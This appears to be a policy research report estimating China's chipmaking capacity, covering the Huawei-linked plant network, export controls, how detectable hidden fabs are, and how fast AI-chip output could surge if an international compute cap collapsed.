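Low and colleagues tried to forecast when domestic machines would be in large-scale commercial use for 7nm chips. They measured how long ASML took to get from early milestones to that point, then applied the same intervals to China. The resulting dates cluster around 2035. China could move faster because it can study ASML's machines, hire its former employees and skip its dead ends. It could also take longer because its suppliers of lenses and lasers have less experience.

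One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and Low and colleagues call the effect of AI on research a large source of uncertainty. They also cite Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who predicts that China will have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography only after 2030.

The news about Aishengna, which came a month after the forecast, doesn't contradict it, because five delivered machines are still a long way from large-scale use at 7nm. The machines could help sooner by taking over simpler layers and freeing ASML machines for difficult ones. If the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 ran at a third of the middle-case speed, they would make about a million exposures a month, as many as eight ASML machines. That would be enough for 25,000 7nm-class wafers if the freed machines were good enough for that work. Low and colleagues recommend watching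 how many domestic machines plants use on real wafers, which is also the best guide to the machines' value in a breakout.

### How new rules would change the stockpile

Announcing controls before they take effect gives buyers time to stock up. The US extended its rules to ASML's NXT:1980Di immersion machine in October 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. That autumn, an economist at the Centre for European Reform attributed a surge in Dutch exports to China to a "buying spree" before the controls took effect (*China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*). The Dutch government took over licensing of the older immersion models in September 2024. China bought more than half of the immersion machines ASML sold that year.

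The main proposal before Congress is the MATCH Act, which in late November 2026 was part of the Senate's annual defense bill. It would ban sales of all immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also end servicing of those already there. A sales ban alone would leave China with the machines it has. If those could already support several times SMIC's 7nm-class capacity, the ban would do little to limit a breakout in the next year or two.

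The ban on servicing could matter more, but experts disagree about which side it would help. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) calls for restricting servicing as well as sales. Chiu argues that continued servicing speeds up China's own lithography work. One plausible reason is that new Chinese machines need to be tested in well-run plants. @lithos_graphein argues that ending servicing would speed up that work, because if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Chinese engineers would be free to take apart a fleet worth more than $25 billion. They would also get the machines' internal operating data, which the plants can't currently see. ASML's finance chief also says the act would speed up Chinese development, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

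Chinese engineers already take ASML machines apart, so continued servicing has not prevented reverse engineering. There are limits to what they can learn this way, as *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues for the more complex EUV machines. The operating data could help them more, because it would show how a machine's behavior changes over years of production.

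For a compute cap, the timing of a service ban matters as much as its strength. A ban imposed now would wear down China's imported machines, but it would also give Chinese plants years to learn to maintain them. If ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing the machines while a cap was in force, their governments could still threaten to end that service when the cap collapsed. Plants that had relied on foreign engineers until then would probably lose output faster after a cutoff, although their production would stay nearly normal for several months.

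## Huawei-linked chip plants and who owns them

Some of the foreign equipment went to chip plants that appear to work for Huawei but formally belong to other companies. In a breakout, their output would add to SMIC's, so an estimate of China's reserve has to include them.

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei had bought at least two existing chip plants and was building three more, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. The association said Huawei had moved into chipmaking in 2022 with about $30 billion in state support. By 2025 the South Korean outlet The Elec had counted seven companies with 11 plants under Huawei's direct or indirect control, DIGITIMES reported. A TechRadar article, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), also gives a figure of 11, which may repeat the older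 count. The plants' products include ordinary memory, phone chips and chips for connected devices, so the number of plants is a poor guide to AI chip production.

### The plants

The best-documented group of plants is in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* says the Financial Times described three related plants there in May 2025, based on insiders, visits to the area and satellite images. The table combines that investigation with Bloomberg's earlier reporting, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, and with later accounts discussed below.

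| Company and place | Product | Last reported stage | Reported link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Guanlan | 7nm-class phone and Ascend processors | Production line under construction in 2025 | Runs the plant itself |
| SiCarrier, Guanlan | Chipmaking machines | Plant complete in 2024 | Began in a Huawei laboratory |
| SwaySure, Guanlan | DRAM | Plant complete in 2024; reports of a joint project with Huawei in 2026 | Investment, shared staff and technology |
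| Pengxinwei (PXW), Shenzhen | Advanced logic | Output unknown | Huawei helped build the plant |
| Pensun, Shenzhen | Logic less advanced than 14nm, by its own account | Sold unused tools by early 2025 | Huawei helped build the plant |
| Pengjin, Shenzhen | Gallium nitride chips, used in power and radio electronics | Clean room under construction in 2024 | Site across the street from PXW |
| SiEn, Qingdao | Chips less advanced than 14nm, by its own account | Sold unused tools by early 2025 | Huawei acquired a plant |
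| DGGMT, Dongguan | Unclear | Tools moved to SMIC by early 2025 | Huawei's own plant |

Bloomberg also reported that Huawei had acquired a plant from JHICC, the memory maker.

The plant Huawei runs in Guanlan would be its first attempt to make advanced chips itself, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, so the plant wasn't yet a large producer.

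SwaySure could matter more in the long run because memory is the tighter constraint. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) describes a state-backed memory plant that Huawei and SwaySure were reportedly building in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether this is a new building or an expansion of the Guanlan plant. TechRadar describes the project as Huawei's attempt to secure its own supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Ascend chips. Huawei denies the reports, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity until about 2030.

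Nobody outside the network seems to know how many wafers these plants can process. Patel and colleagues cited reports that the Huawei plants' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but later evidence makes this unlikely. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources gave a low figure for China's total advanced output, and smaller chip designers were still short of SMIC capacity in July. If Huawei had moved much of its production to its own plants, SMIC should have had more capacity for the smaller designers.

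Spending on equipment gives a rough upper limit on the network's capacity. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that the network would buy $7.3 billion worth of foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. The total for 2023 and 2024 is about $13 billion. If 7nm-class capacity costs $200 million in equipment for every 1,000 wafers a month, a round number for illustration, that would pay for a capacity of 65,000 wafers a month.

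The real capacity must be far lower, because the network also bought equipment to make memory and older chips, and some for engineers to copy. Some of the machines later went to SMIC, so adding the network's purchases to SMIC's expanded capacity would count them twice.

### How Huawei's role becomes hard to see

City investment funds own much of the network. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) reports that, according to China's corporate registry, SiCarrier is wholly owned by Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-owned investment company. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki describes the same fund as a major backer of PXW and SwaySure. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that SiCarrier and the state-owned SwaySure formally own two of the three Guanlan plants, which implies that Huawei owns only the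 third.

According to Stokols, Huawei provides technical direction and demand, while state investors own many of the companies and buildings. Searching shareholder lists for Huawei would therefore miss most of its influence.

Staff and technology also connect the companies. TrendForce reports that SiCarrier came out of a Huawei laboratory. According to Stokols, the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as an alias for SiCarrier. Patel and colleagues reported that SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion and was using it to build plants for Huawei, run by Huawei employees. Huawei denies links to SiCarrier and SwaySure, but industry experts told the Financial Times that Huawei supports both with money, people and technology.

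Companies the US has not restricted can also buy equipment that their restricted neighbors cannot. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* used satellite images to show that Pengjin, which was unrestricted in October 2024, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, which was restricted. Pensun's new plant stood next to one of SMIC's. SMIC had two buildings joined by an overhead track that automatically moves wafers between them. The US restricted one building, but the other could still import advanced tools for older chips.

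CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how such a purchase worked from start to finish:

1. SiEn and Pensun told American toolmakers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and denied any affiliation with Huawei.
2. They bought etching, coating and inspection machines, often without needing a license.
3. They had too few customers to use all the machines, and some never ran.
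4. In late 2024 Huawei arranged for SMIC to take the machines it needed from both companies and from Huawei's Dongguan plant.
5. By the end of March 2025 the machines were at SMIC's most advanced plant, either installed or waiting for installation.

The account depends on unnamed industry sources, but it fits the earlier evidence that SMIC wasn't held back by a lack of lithography machines. It is also an example of a breakout reserve, because the machines sat idle under one company's name until a plant that needed them took them over.

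Huawei has also invested openly in more than 60 semiconductor companies through its investment company Hubble and similar firms, according to KrASIA's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*. TrendForce reports that Huawei owns only 4% of Vertilite, which opened a plant for optical communications chips in September 2025, and has a stake in Winscene, which is building a photoresist factory. Winscene could eventually reduce China's dependence on Japanese photoresist.

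Customers can be as hard to identify as owners. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, examined MaxOne, a Chinese semiconductor supplier that made more than a third of its sales to an unnamed "Company B" for three years in a row. Kharon found similar gaps in other companies' filings and concluded that the unnamed customer was probably Huawei.

Much of this has an innocent explanation, since a city fund that pays for a toolmaker, a memory maker and a logic plant would naturally put them near each other and encourage them to cooperate. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* notes that chipmakers and toolmakers often work together on production lines, though usually less closely than this. But a shared investor doesn't explain why the US government lists a Huawei department as another name for SiCarrier.

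Huawei probably directs much of SiCarrier's work and has strong influence over SwaySure. The evidence linking Pengjin to Huawei is much weaker, since it relies heavily on the company's address. In a breakout these differences would hardly matter, because the government could give orders to a plant owned by Shenzhen as easily as to one owned by Huawei.

### How the US responded

The main US measure against the network is the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive goods and technology under US export controls. According to CSIS, the US added Huawei in May 2019, originally for selling technology to Iran in violation of sanctions and obstructing the investigation. JHICC and PXW were on the list by 2023.

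In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US was considering restrictions on SiEn, SwaySure, Pensun and CXMT, according to the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. That December the US added ten companies to its Entity List because of the risk that they would help Huawei make advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). The ten included SiCarrier, SwaySure, SiEn, Pensun (under its Chinese name, Pengxinxu) and Yuliangsheng, the lithography company whose machine SMIC later tested. CXMT was not among them.

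The restrictions also varied by company. For SwaySure, SiEn and Pensun, the license requirement extends to certain foreign-made equipment that depends on American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that PXW and JHICC came under the same stricter rule. SiCarrier did not come under that rule. Officials still consider applications to sell less sensitive equipment to Pensun and SwaySure case by case.

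These restrictions took effect after the network had done much of what they were meant to prevent. By then, SiCarrier and SwaySure had finished their Guanlan plants, the network had spent billions of dollars on foreign tools, and SMIC was negotiating for the machines at SiEn and Pensun.

In September 2025, the US issued a rule that would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The government suspended the rule that November under an understanding with China. It has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Kharon warns that unlisted subsidiaries can still act for their parent companies while the rule is suspended.

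Even if it were in force, the rule would miss much of this network. It would cover a majority-owned subsidiary of SiCarrier, because SiCarrier is on the list. But it would not cover a new sister company owned by the Shenzhen fund unless the US listed the fund too, and Huawei's 4% stake in Vertilite is far below the threshold. Huawei's influence seems to come mainly from its engineers and its orders, which a rule based on ownership does not capture.

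A separate rule from November 2026 gives foreign plants and packaging companies fewer ways to accept advanced chips from designers the US has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchases from TSMC through Sophgo, but it does nothing about plants in China.

### Three meanings of covert capacity

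The phrase "covert capacity" can describe three situations:

- **An undiscovered plant:** outsiders don't know that the building exists, or don't know that it makes chips.
- **A misdescribed plant:** outsiders know about the plant, but its operator gives a false account of what it makes.
- **A plant with a hidden controller:** outsiders know about the plant and its products, but not who really directs it.

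The public evidence is strongest for hidden controllers. SiCarrier and SwaySure have names, addresses and visible buildings, and the dispute is about Huawei's role.

There is some evidence of false descriptions, mostly about equipment. If CSIS's sources are right, SiEn and Pensun misrepresented who was behind their purchases, and machines sold for making older chips ended up on a 7nm line. That doesn't show that either plant secretly made 7nm chips, and neither had enough work for all its machines.

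No public evidence points to an undiscovered advanced plant, but a well-hidden one would leave little evidence. China has also had little reason to build a hidden plant, because no agreement limits its chip production today. Hiding Huawei's role has helped the network buy foreign machines, whereas hiding a building would have added difficulties and brought few benefits. A production cap would change those incentives, so China's behavior under export controls is a poor guide to how it would behave under a cap.

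Hidden control would also matter less under a cap, because an agreement that bound China as a state would cover every plant on its territory, whoever owned it. It would still be a problem if each company had to declare its own plants, since Huawei could leave out SwaySure's and truthfully say it doesn't own them. Listing plants by location would avoid this.

### Whether a hidden plant could make AI chips

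Koopmanschap and Barten argue that plants able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. They expect smaller secret plants to become feasible as the amount of computing power that matters falls, but they think such plants would still be easier to find than data centers that break the same limit.

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, similarly argues that the AI chip supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, though it acknowledges that China has an emerging chain of its own.

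That exception matters because a secret plant in China could get a working process, experienced engineers and machines from SMIC, while one in most other countries would have to start from nothing. SMIC has licensed its 7nm-class processes to Hua Hong, which shows that a second company can receive them. Some of Koopmanschap and Barten's reasons also don't apply to Ascend chips. For example, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines wouldn't stop a plant that uses only DUV.

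Complexity is still a serious obstacle. A production line needs many kinds of machines, and if it has only one of each, any breakdown stops production. CSIS also points out that engineers improve yields by experimenting during production, so yields improve slowly on a line that processes few wafers.

Size is a weaker argument, because a hidden line could be much smaller than a commercial plant. The table compares a line that makes 2,000 wafers a month with a plant that makes 25,000. The electricity and water figures are based on 2,000 kilowatt-hours and 8 cubic meters per wafer, which are rough guesses for an advanced plant. Scanner numbers and computing power per wafer come from the middle estimates in earlier sections.

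| | Small hidden line | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 2,000 | 25,000 |
| Immersion scanners | 1 | 8 |
| Average power | 6 MW | 69 MW |
| Water per day | 530 m³ | 6,700 m³ |
| H100-equivalents per month | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Power needed to run one month's output | 20 MW or more | 250 MW or more |

By this estimate, the small line would use less than a third of the power needed to run one month's output of its chips. This weakens the claim that a secret plant would be easier to find than a secret data center, at least by its electricity use. China could also keep the finished chips in storage, where they need no power, until the cap collapsed.

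Making 50,000 Ascend 950PRs a month for a year would add 240,000 H100-equivalents, a little over three months of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The operator wouldn't need a secret memory plant because it could buy the low-power DRAM as if for phones. The DRAM for each month's chips would take about 5,400 wafers, or 1.5% of CXMT's capacity. Packaging 50,000 chips a month would be harder to disguise.

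A real hidden production line would almost certainly produce less. If breakdowns and poor yields cut its output by three quarters, it would make 60,000 H100-equivalents in a year. That is six times the number a state would need to exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit within three days, so even a line performing this poorly could matter under a strict cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right about a full-scale plant, but their argument is less convincing for a small production line in China, especially one inside an existing factory. Much depends on what counts as a frontier chip. If it means Nvidia's latest products, no Chinese plant can make them, hidden or not, but a state could train a dangerous model on weaker chips.

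The argument that a chip plant's size and complexity make it hard to hide doesn't cover a known plant whose production is misdescribed. Many of the machines that make 28nm chips can also make 7nm chips, and a plant that makes ordinary DRAM could produce some of the dies for high-bandwidth memory. For known plants, Koopmanschap and Barten separately propose halting production wherever inspectors can't track it. Applying that rule depends on what inspectors can see inside the plant, which its size and complexity don't determine.

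The argument also does not apply to hidden control. The Guanlan plants are large and complex, and their construction was visible by satellite, but outsiders still disagreed about who controlled them while they were being built.

### What gives a plant away

Construction is the most visible sign of an advanced plant, which needs a large clean room with constantly filtered air, a vibration-resistant floor and a great deal of cooling equipment. Satellite images show how Guanlan changed between 2022 and April 2025. The SiCarrier and SwaySure plants took about two years to build, long enough for satellites to photograph the sites many times. But satellites could easily miss a small clean room inside an existing factory.

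A chip plant uses electricity at a steady rate day and night. A 69-megawatt commercial plant would stand out in a power company's records, but a 6-megawatt line would be much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten include chip plants among the industrial customers whose steady demand could hide a data center, and such customers could hide a chip plant in the same way. The small line would also be hard to find in water records, since it would use about as much water as a few thousand people do at home.

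Gases may be more revealing. Chip plants use so much nitrogen that they often extract it from the air on site, and they need specialty gases that few other industries buy. The US added several Chinese suppliers of such gases to the Entity List in December 2024 because it believed they supported chipmaking for military use. Inspectors could compare a supplier's deliveries with the needs of declared plants. A misdescribed plant would pass a crude check because it has a good reason to buy the gases, and outsiders would need detailed records to notice that it was buying too much.

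Foreign toolmakers are an unusually good source on where their machines are, because they deliver and service them. A scanner that ASML's engineers visit regularly is hard to move without their noticing. The information is less reliable for other equipment. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* points out that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them to any plant later, and the transfers from SiEn and Pensun show that this is a practical risk. Outside governments would lose much of this knowledge if servicing were banned, or if the plants switched to SiCarrier's machines, whose locations no foreign company would know.

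People are the best source on what a plant makes and who controls it. The Financial Times relied on insiders to connect the Guanlan plants to Huawei, because photographs couldn't show who ran them. Similarly, an investor quoted by CSIS says that thousands of people work at Huawei's lithography laboratory in Shenzhen, cut off from friends and family, yet anyone can see the building on Google Earth.

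These sources are becoming harder to reach. In 2024 China's semiconductor industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry, according to American Affairs. The Chinese government later blacklisted TechInsights for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's chips through an intermediary. Teardowns by firms like TechInsights can identify the process used to make a chip, and sometimes its manufacturer, but only after someone obtains the chip. If a plant sent all its output to a government warehouse, these firms would have no chips from it to examine.

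## How fast output could rise after a cap collapsed

A government that broke out of a compute cap would get its extra chips first from parts in storage, then from wafers already in the plants, and then from wafers started after the collapse. New production lines would probably add nothing for more than a year. The total at any date depends on these delays and on the surge output, the rate of production China could reach if it gave AI chips priority over everything else.

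### The calendar of a surge

| Source of chips | When chips arrive | Basis for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dies and memory | From 1–2 months | Packaging times |
| Unfinished AI wafers | Between 2 and 8 months | Up to six months of processing, then packaging |
| New wafers in running plants | From 5–8 months | A full cycle |
| Uninstalled tools | From 16–24 months | SMIC's record with new lines |
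| New plants | From about 30 months | Chinese construction times plus a cycle |

Stored parts only need packaging, which takes about two months for an Ascend by JP Morgan's estimate and one to two months at TSMC. Those times are for a single batch, and a large stockpile would take longer. To finish the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, at an 80% packaging yield, Chinese lines have to start about 156,000 packages a month. At that rate, the highest of the earlier estimates for Huawei's spare logic dies, enough for 950,000 packages, would take six months to package. The yield may be lower. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of Ascend 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech. At that yield, the stockpile would produce about 50,000 fewer finished chips.

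Buyers can build a stockpile quickly if they know a restriction is coming. The US announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between, enough for about 700,000 working 910Cs, or 560,000 H100-equivalents. China can no longer buy foreign HBM on that scale, but a cap announced months in advance would give Chinese plants a similar reason to stockpile their own parts.

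Unfinished AI wafers would arrive over the following months, starting with those closest to completion. A plant can speed some of them up. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC sped up wafers that were close to shipment and slowed some new work because customers needed wafers urgently, according to Longport's *SMIC (Trans)*, a record of the company's earnings call. SMIC delivered more that quarter from the same total capacity. The call covered SMIC's whole business, not just its 7nm-class lines, but the method should work on those lines too. It mostly brings deliveries forward, because the slowed work comes out later, so it would help a government that wanted chips within six months but do very little for one planning for two years.

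New wafers need the full cycle of five months in Epoch AI's model or eight in JP Morgan's estimate.

Tools that aren't yet installed would take much longer to add output. SMIC needs around 16 months to build a line, put a product on it and get the customer's final approval, according to Longport. Customers spend part of that time testing, and a government could shorten this step by accepting chips from an unproven line. If production wafers were started only after approval, the first chips would arrive after about 24 months.

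A lack of supporting equipment could add to the delay. SMIC told investors that it had bought some key equipment early because of external pressures but had not yet bought the equipment that supports it, according to Roadshowing, an investor information site. Futu, a brokerage, lists the resulting mismatch in delivery times among the company's risks. Some of the equipment in China's warehouses may therefore be of little use in a breakout until the supporting equipment arrives.

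Chinese chip plants built in the 2010s took an average of 675 days, or about 22 months, according to TrendForce's summary of the CSET report *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). Adding an eight-month cycle gives 30 months. Even very experienced builders aren't much faster. Semiconductor Digest cites a very large plant in Taiwan that took about 20 months. It describes plants of that class as having 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for power, gases, water and other needs, so engineers have about 100,000 connections to install and test.

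SMIC's ordinary expansion shows roughly how much capacity can be added in a year. The company expected to spend about $8.1 billion in 2026 and add capacity for roughly 40,000 12-inch wafers a month by the end of the year, according to Dolphin Research, an equity research service. That would raise its total capacity by about 8% from the end of 2025, and the increase includes capacity for older kinds of chips. For the first year or two of a breakout, the surge in output would therefore have to come mainly from existing lines.

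### A simple model

The calendar reduces to a short formula:

extra compute by month t = stored compute + (surge output − permitted output) × (t − cycle time)

Output is measured in H100-equivalents per month. The formula applies once t is longer than the cycle time. Before then, the only extra compute comes from storage. Permitted output is what the cap allowed plants to make, which the other side already expected.

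Suppose the cap permitted no AI chips, nothing was in storage, and surge output was 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 83,000 a month. With an eight-month production cycle, plants would deliver chips only in the last four months of the first year, for a total of about 330,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year and 1.33 million after two years. With a five-month cycle, the totals would be about 580,000 and 1.58 million.

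The shorter cycle time matters mostly in the first year, when it gives 75% more compute than the longer one. By the end of the second year, the gain is 19%.

Surge output is much less certain than the cycle time. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents. They also calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year, or 4 million H100-equivalents, if it had HBM for every advanced logic die China could produce. At a 40% yield on dies of that size, 5 million chips would take about 33,000 wafers a month, which is within the range of 25,000 to 45,000 estimated earlier for SMIC. If all the capacity in that range went to Ascend 950s, at 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, surge output would be between 3 million and 5.4 million H100-equivalents a year.

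3DTested attributes to SemiAnalysis a more aggressive projection that SMIC could make over 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 with half its capacity and a yield below 50%. That yield is too low for so many dies. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers a quarter, or 7.2 million dies at 80 per wafer, so making 5 million good ones would require a yield of almost 70%.

| Surge output per year | After 1 year, 8-month cycle | After 1 year, 5-month cycle | After 2 years, 8-month cycle | After 2 years, 5-month cycle |
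|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 0.08 million | 0.15 million | 0.33 million | 0.40 million |
| 1 million | 0.33 million | 0.58 million | 1.33 million | 1.58 million |
| 3 million | 1.0 million | 1.75 million | 4.0 million | 4.75 million |
| 5.4 million | 1.8 million | 3.15 million | 7.2 million | 8.55 million |

Stored compute adds to these totals. If Huawei had parts for 600,000 H100-equivalents, the high estimate given earlier for its spare dies, the base case after one year would rise from 330,000 to 930,000. Storage would account for almost two thirds of that total, but less than a third of the total after two years.

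The formula also assumes, optimistically, that plants reach full surge output as soon as the first new wafers come out. If output instead rises steadily from zero over six months, plants lose the equivalent of three months of full production by the end of the ramp. In the base case with an eight-month cycle, the first-year total falls from 330,000 to about 110,000, and the two-year total falls from 1.33 million to 1.08 million.

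#### When memory lags behind logic

An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the scarcer one limits the total:

extra compute by month t = stored compute + the smaller of (compute the new logic dies could supply) and (compute the new memory could support)

Supplies of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not necessarily rise together. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Earlier that month, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM.

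CXMT has many ordinary memory lines, and Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its memory wafers. Half of CXMT's 350,000 wafers a month would yield about 34 million stacks a year at the 16 good stacks per wafer assumed earlier. But in September 2025 CXMT had not installed the tools needed to convert those lines to HBM. Dolphin Research also reported SMIC's managers as saying that new capacity for standard memory typically takes about nine months to show up in consumer products.

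If CXMT needed six months to convert enough lines to HBM and another nine to get that memory into finished chips, China would have only enough HBM for 10,000 H100-equivalents a month until month 15. That is roughly Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of what Chinese HBM supports. The logic plants would supply enough dies for 83,000 a month from month eight.

| | Memory keeps up | Memory arrives in month 15 |
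|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 330,000 | 40,000 |
| After 2 years | 1.33 million | 820,000 |
| Logic dies waiting in month 15, in H100-equivalents | 0 | 510,000 |

The HBM shortage would sharply reduce chip output in the first year, but most of the logic dies would still be usable. If CXMT then made enough HBM for 167,000 H100-equivalents a month, packaging plants could use up the waiting dies by about month 21, and total output over the two years would be the same as without the delay.

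Huawei could avoid much of this delay by building 950PRs, which don't need HBM but are less versatile.

### Switching phone-chip lines

The quickest way to get more logic wafers for AI chips is to stop making phone processors. The Ascend 950PR uses SMIC's N+3 process, according to Tom's Hardware, as does the Kirin 9030 phone chip. A line that makes one should be able to make the other with a different set of masks, which SMIC already has because it makes both chips.

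The plant would switch simply by starting AI wafers instead of phone wafers. Phone wafers already in the line would keep coming out for about six months, so Huawei could keep selling new phones for some time while the AI dies were being made. SMIC has already shifted production for commercial reasons. During the memory shortage, it moved as much capacity as possible to memory products and related logic chips, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC Fourth-Quarter Profit Jumps 23% as China’s Chip Self-Sufficiency Push Pays Off*.

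As a rough estimate, 100 million Huawei phones in three years, or 33 million a year, would require roughly 100,000 wafers a year at about 320 good phone dies per wafer. If those wafers carried Ascend 950 dies instead, each would supply enough dies for 25 packages, for a total of about 2.6 million packages a year.

Huawei sells more phones than that. It shipped 47.6 million in China in 2024 and 46.7 million in 2025, about 94 million in two years, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TelecomLead's *Huawei Regains Top Spot in China Smartphone Market Amid Market Challenges*. In the second quarter of 2026, its shipments rose roughly 20% from a year earlier, even though the Chinese market shrank, according to IDC (2026).

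| Assumptions | Phones per year | Phone wafers per year | Ascend 950 packages from the same wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 33 million | 104,000 | 2.6 million |
| 2025 shipments, 137 mm² dies | 46.7 million | 146,000 | 3.6 million |
| 2025 shipments, 107 mm² dies | 46.7 million | 104,000 | 2.6 million |
| 2025 shipments plus 20%, 137 mm² dies | 56 million | 175,000 | 4.4 million |
| 2025 shipments, 137 mm² dies, 46% phone yield | 46.7 million | 221,000 | 1.6 million |

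The smaller die is the Kirin 9000S of 2023, which measures about 107 square millimeters according to 3DTested. More of them fit on a wafer, so phones need fewer wafers and leave less capacity to redirect. The last row uses a consultant's lower estimate of SMIC's yield on phone dies. With lower yields, phones take up more wafers that could be redirected, but the yield of the larger AI dies drops so much more that the number of packages falls. That row is probably too pessimistic, because the standard yield formula seems to underestimate yields for large dies.

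In the second row, 3.6 million packages would yield 2.9 million working chips, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. That alone would exceed the surge output in the base case.

Two of the assumptions make this figure too high. Some of Huawei's cheaper phones may not have a 7nm-class processor from SMIC. Others have one made on the older N+2 process, and the N+2 lines could at first make only the older 910 dies, which provide about 4.5 H100-equivalents per wafer instead of 10. If half of the phone wafers were N+2, the total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. These overestimates are partly offset because the shipments exclude phones that Huawei sells outside China.

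The dies would still need memory. To finish about 300,000 950PRs a month, China would have to redirect around 32,000 DRAM wafers a month, or 9% of CXMT's capacity. The cancelled phones would free much of this. At 12 gigabytes each, 46.7 million phones would use about 560 million gigabytes a year, while 3.6 million 950PRs with 128 gigabytes each would need 470 million. HBM versions would need about 76,000 HBM wafers a month at a 25% yield, two and a half times the capacity CXMT was due to reach by the end of 2026.

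Patel and colleagues see little strategic reason for Huawei to keep making phone chips at home. Consumers could instead buy phones from other Chinese brands, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, which get their processors from TSMC. But if a cap collapsed in a crisis, the US might cut those brands off from TSMC too, and China would then have to choose between phones and AI chips. A government that thought AI was decisive could still accept a year without new phones, particularly since people can keep using the ones they have.

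### How the starting state changes the answer

Everything so far assumes that the plants are running when the cap collapses, which would depend on the cap's terms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows for monitored AI chip production, plants that make only other chips, and decommissioned plants. Scher and colleagues worry that a party could build up a supply chain under the agreement and then withdraw.

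Four starting states cover the main possibilities:

- **Full civilian output:** plants make phone chips and also AI chips for permitted uses.
- **No AI dies:** plants run normally but may make only other products.
- **Idle but ready:** plants have stopped, with machines in place and some staff.
- **Dismantled:** someone has removed or destroyed the machines.

The next table compares them. It counts every chip made after the collapse, without subtracting permitted output, because a rival would care about all of them. It leaves out stored parts and assumes an eight-month cycle. The one-year and two-year columns use a surge output of 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and the last column uses 3 million.

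| Starting state | First chips from new wafers | Made after 1 year | Made after 2 years | Months to reach 1 million | Months at triple the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full civilian output | Month 8 | 0.67 million | 1.67 million | 16 | 11 |
| No AI dies | Month 8 | 0.22 million | 1.21 million | 22 | 14 |
| Idle but ready | Month 14 | 0 | 0.59 million | 29 | 20 |
| Dismantled, machines stored | Month 24 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 30 |
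| Dismantled, machines destroyed | Month 30 or later | 0 | 0 | 45 or more | 36 or more |

Under full civilian output, chips from wafers already in production keep arriving during the first eight months. In the table, these come to 42,000 H100-equivalents a month, which is Huawei's average 2026 rate without foreign HBM.

A ban on AI dies would remove those wafers but leave almost everything else in place. Phone production would keep the machines tuned and the engineers in practice, but work specific to AI chips, such as packaging and keeping yields up on large dies, would suffer. In the table, output from new wafers is assumed to start at half its normal level and recover within six months. On those assumptions, the ban cuts the first-year total by two thirds but the two-year total by only about a quarter.

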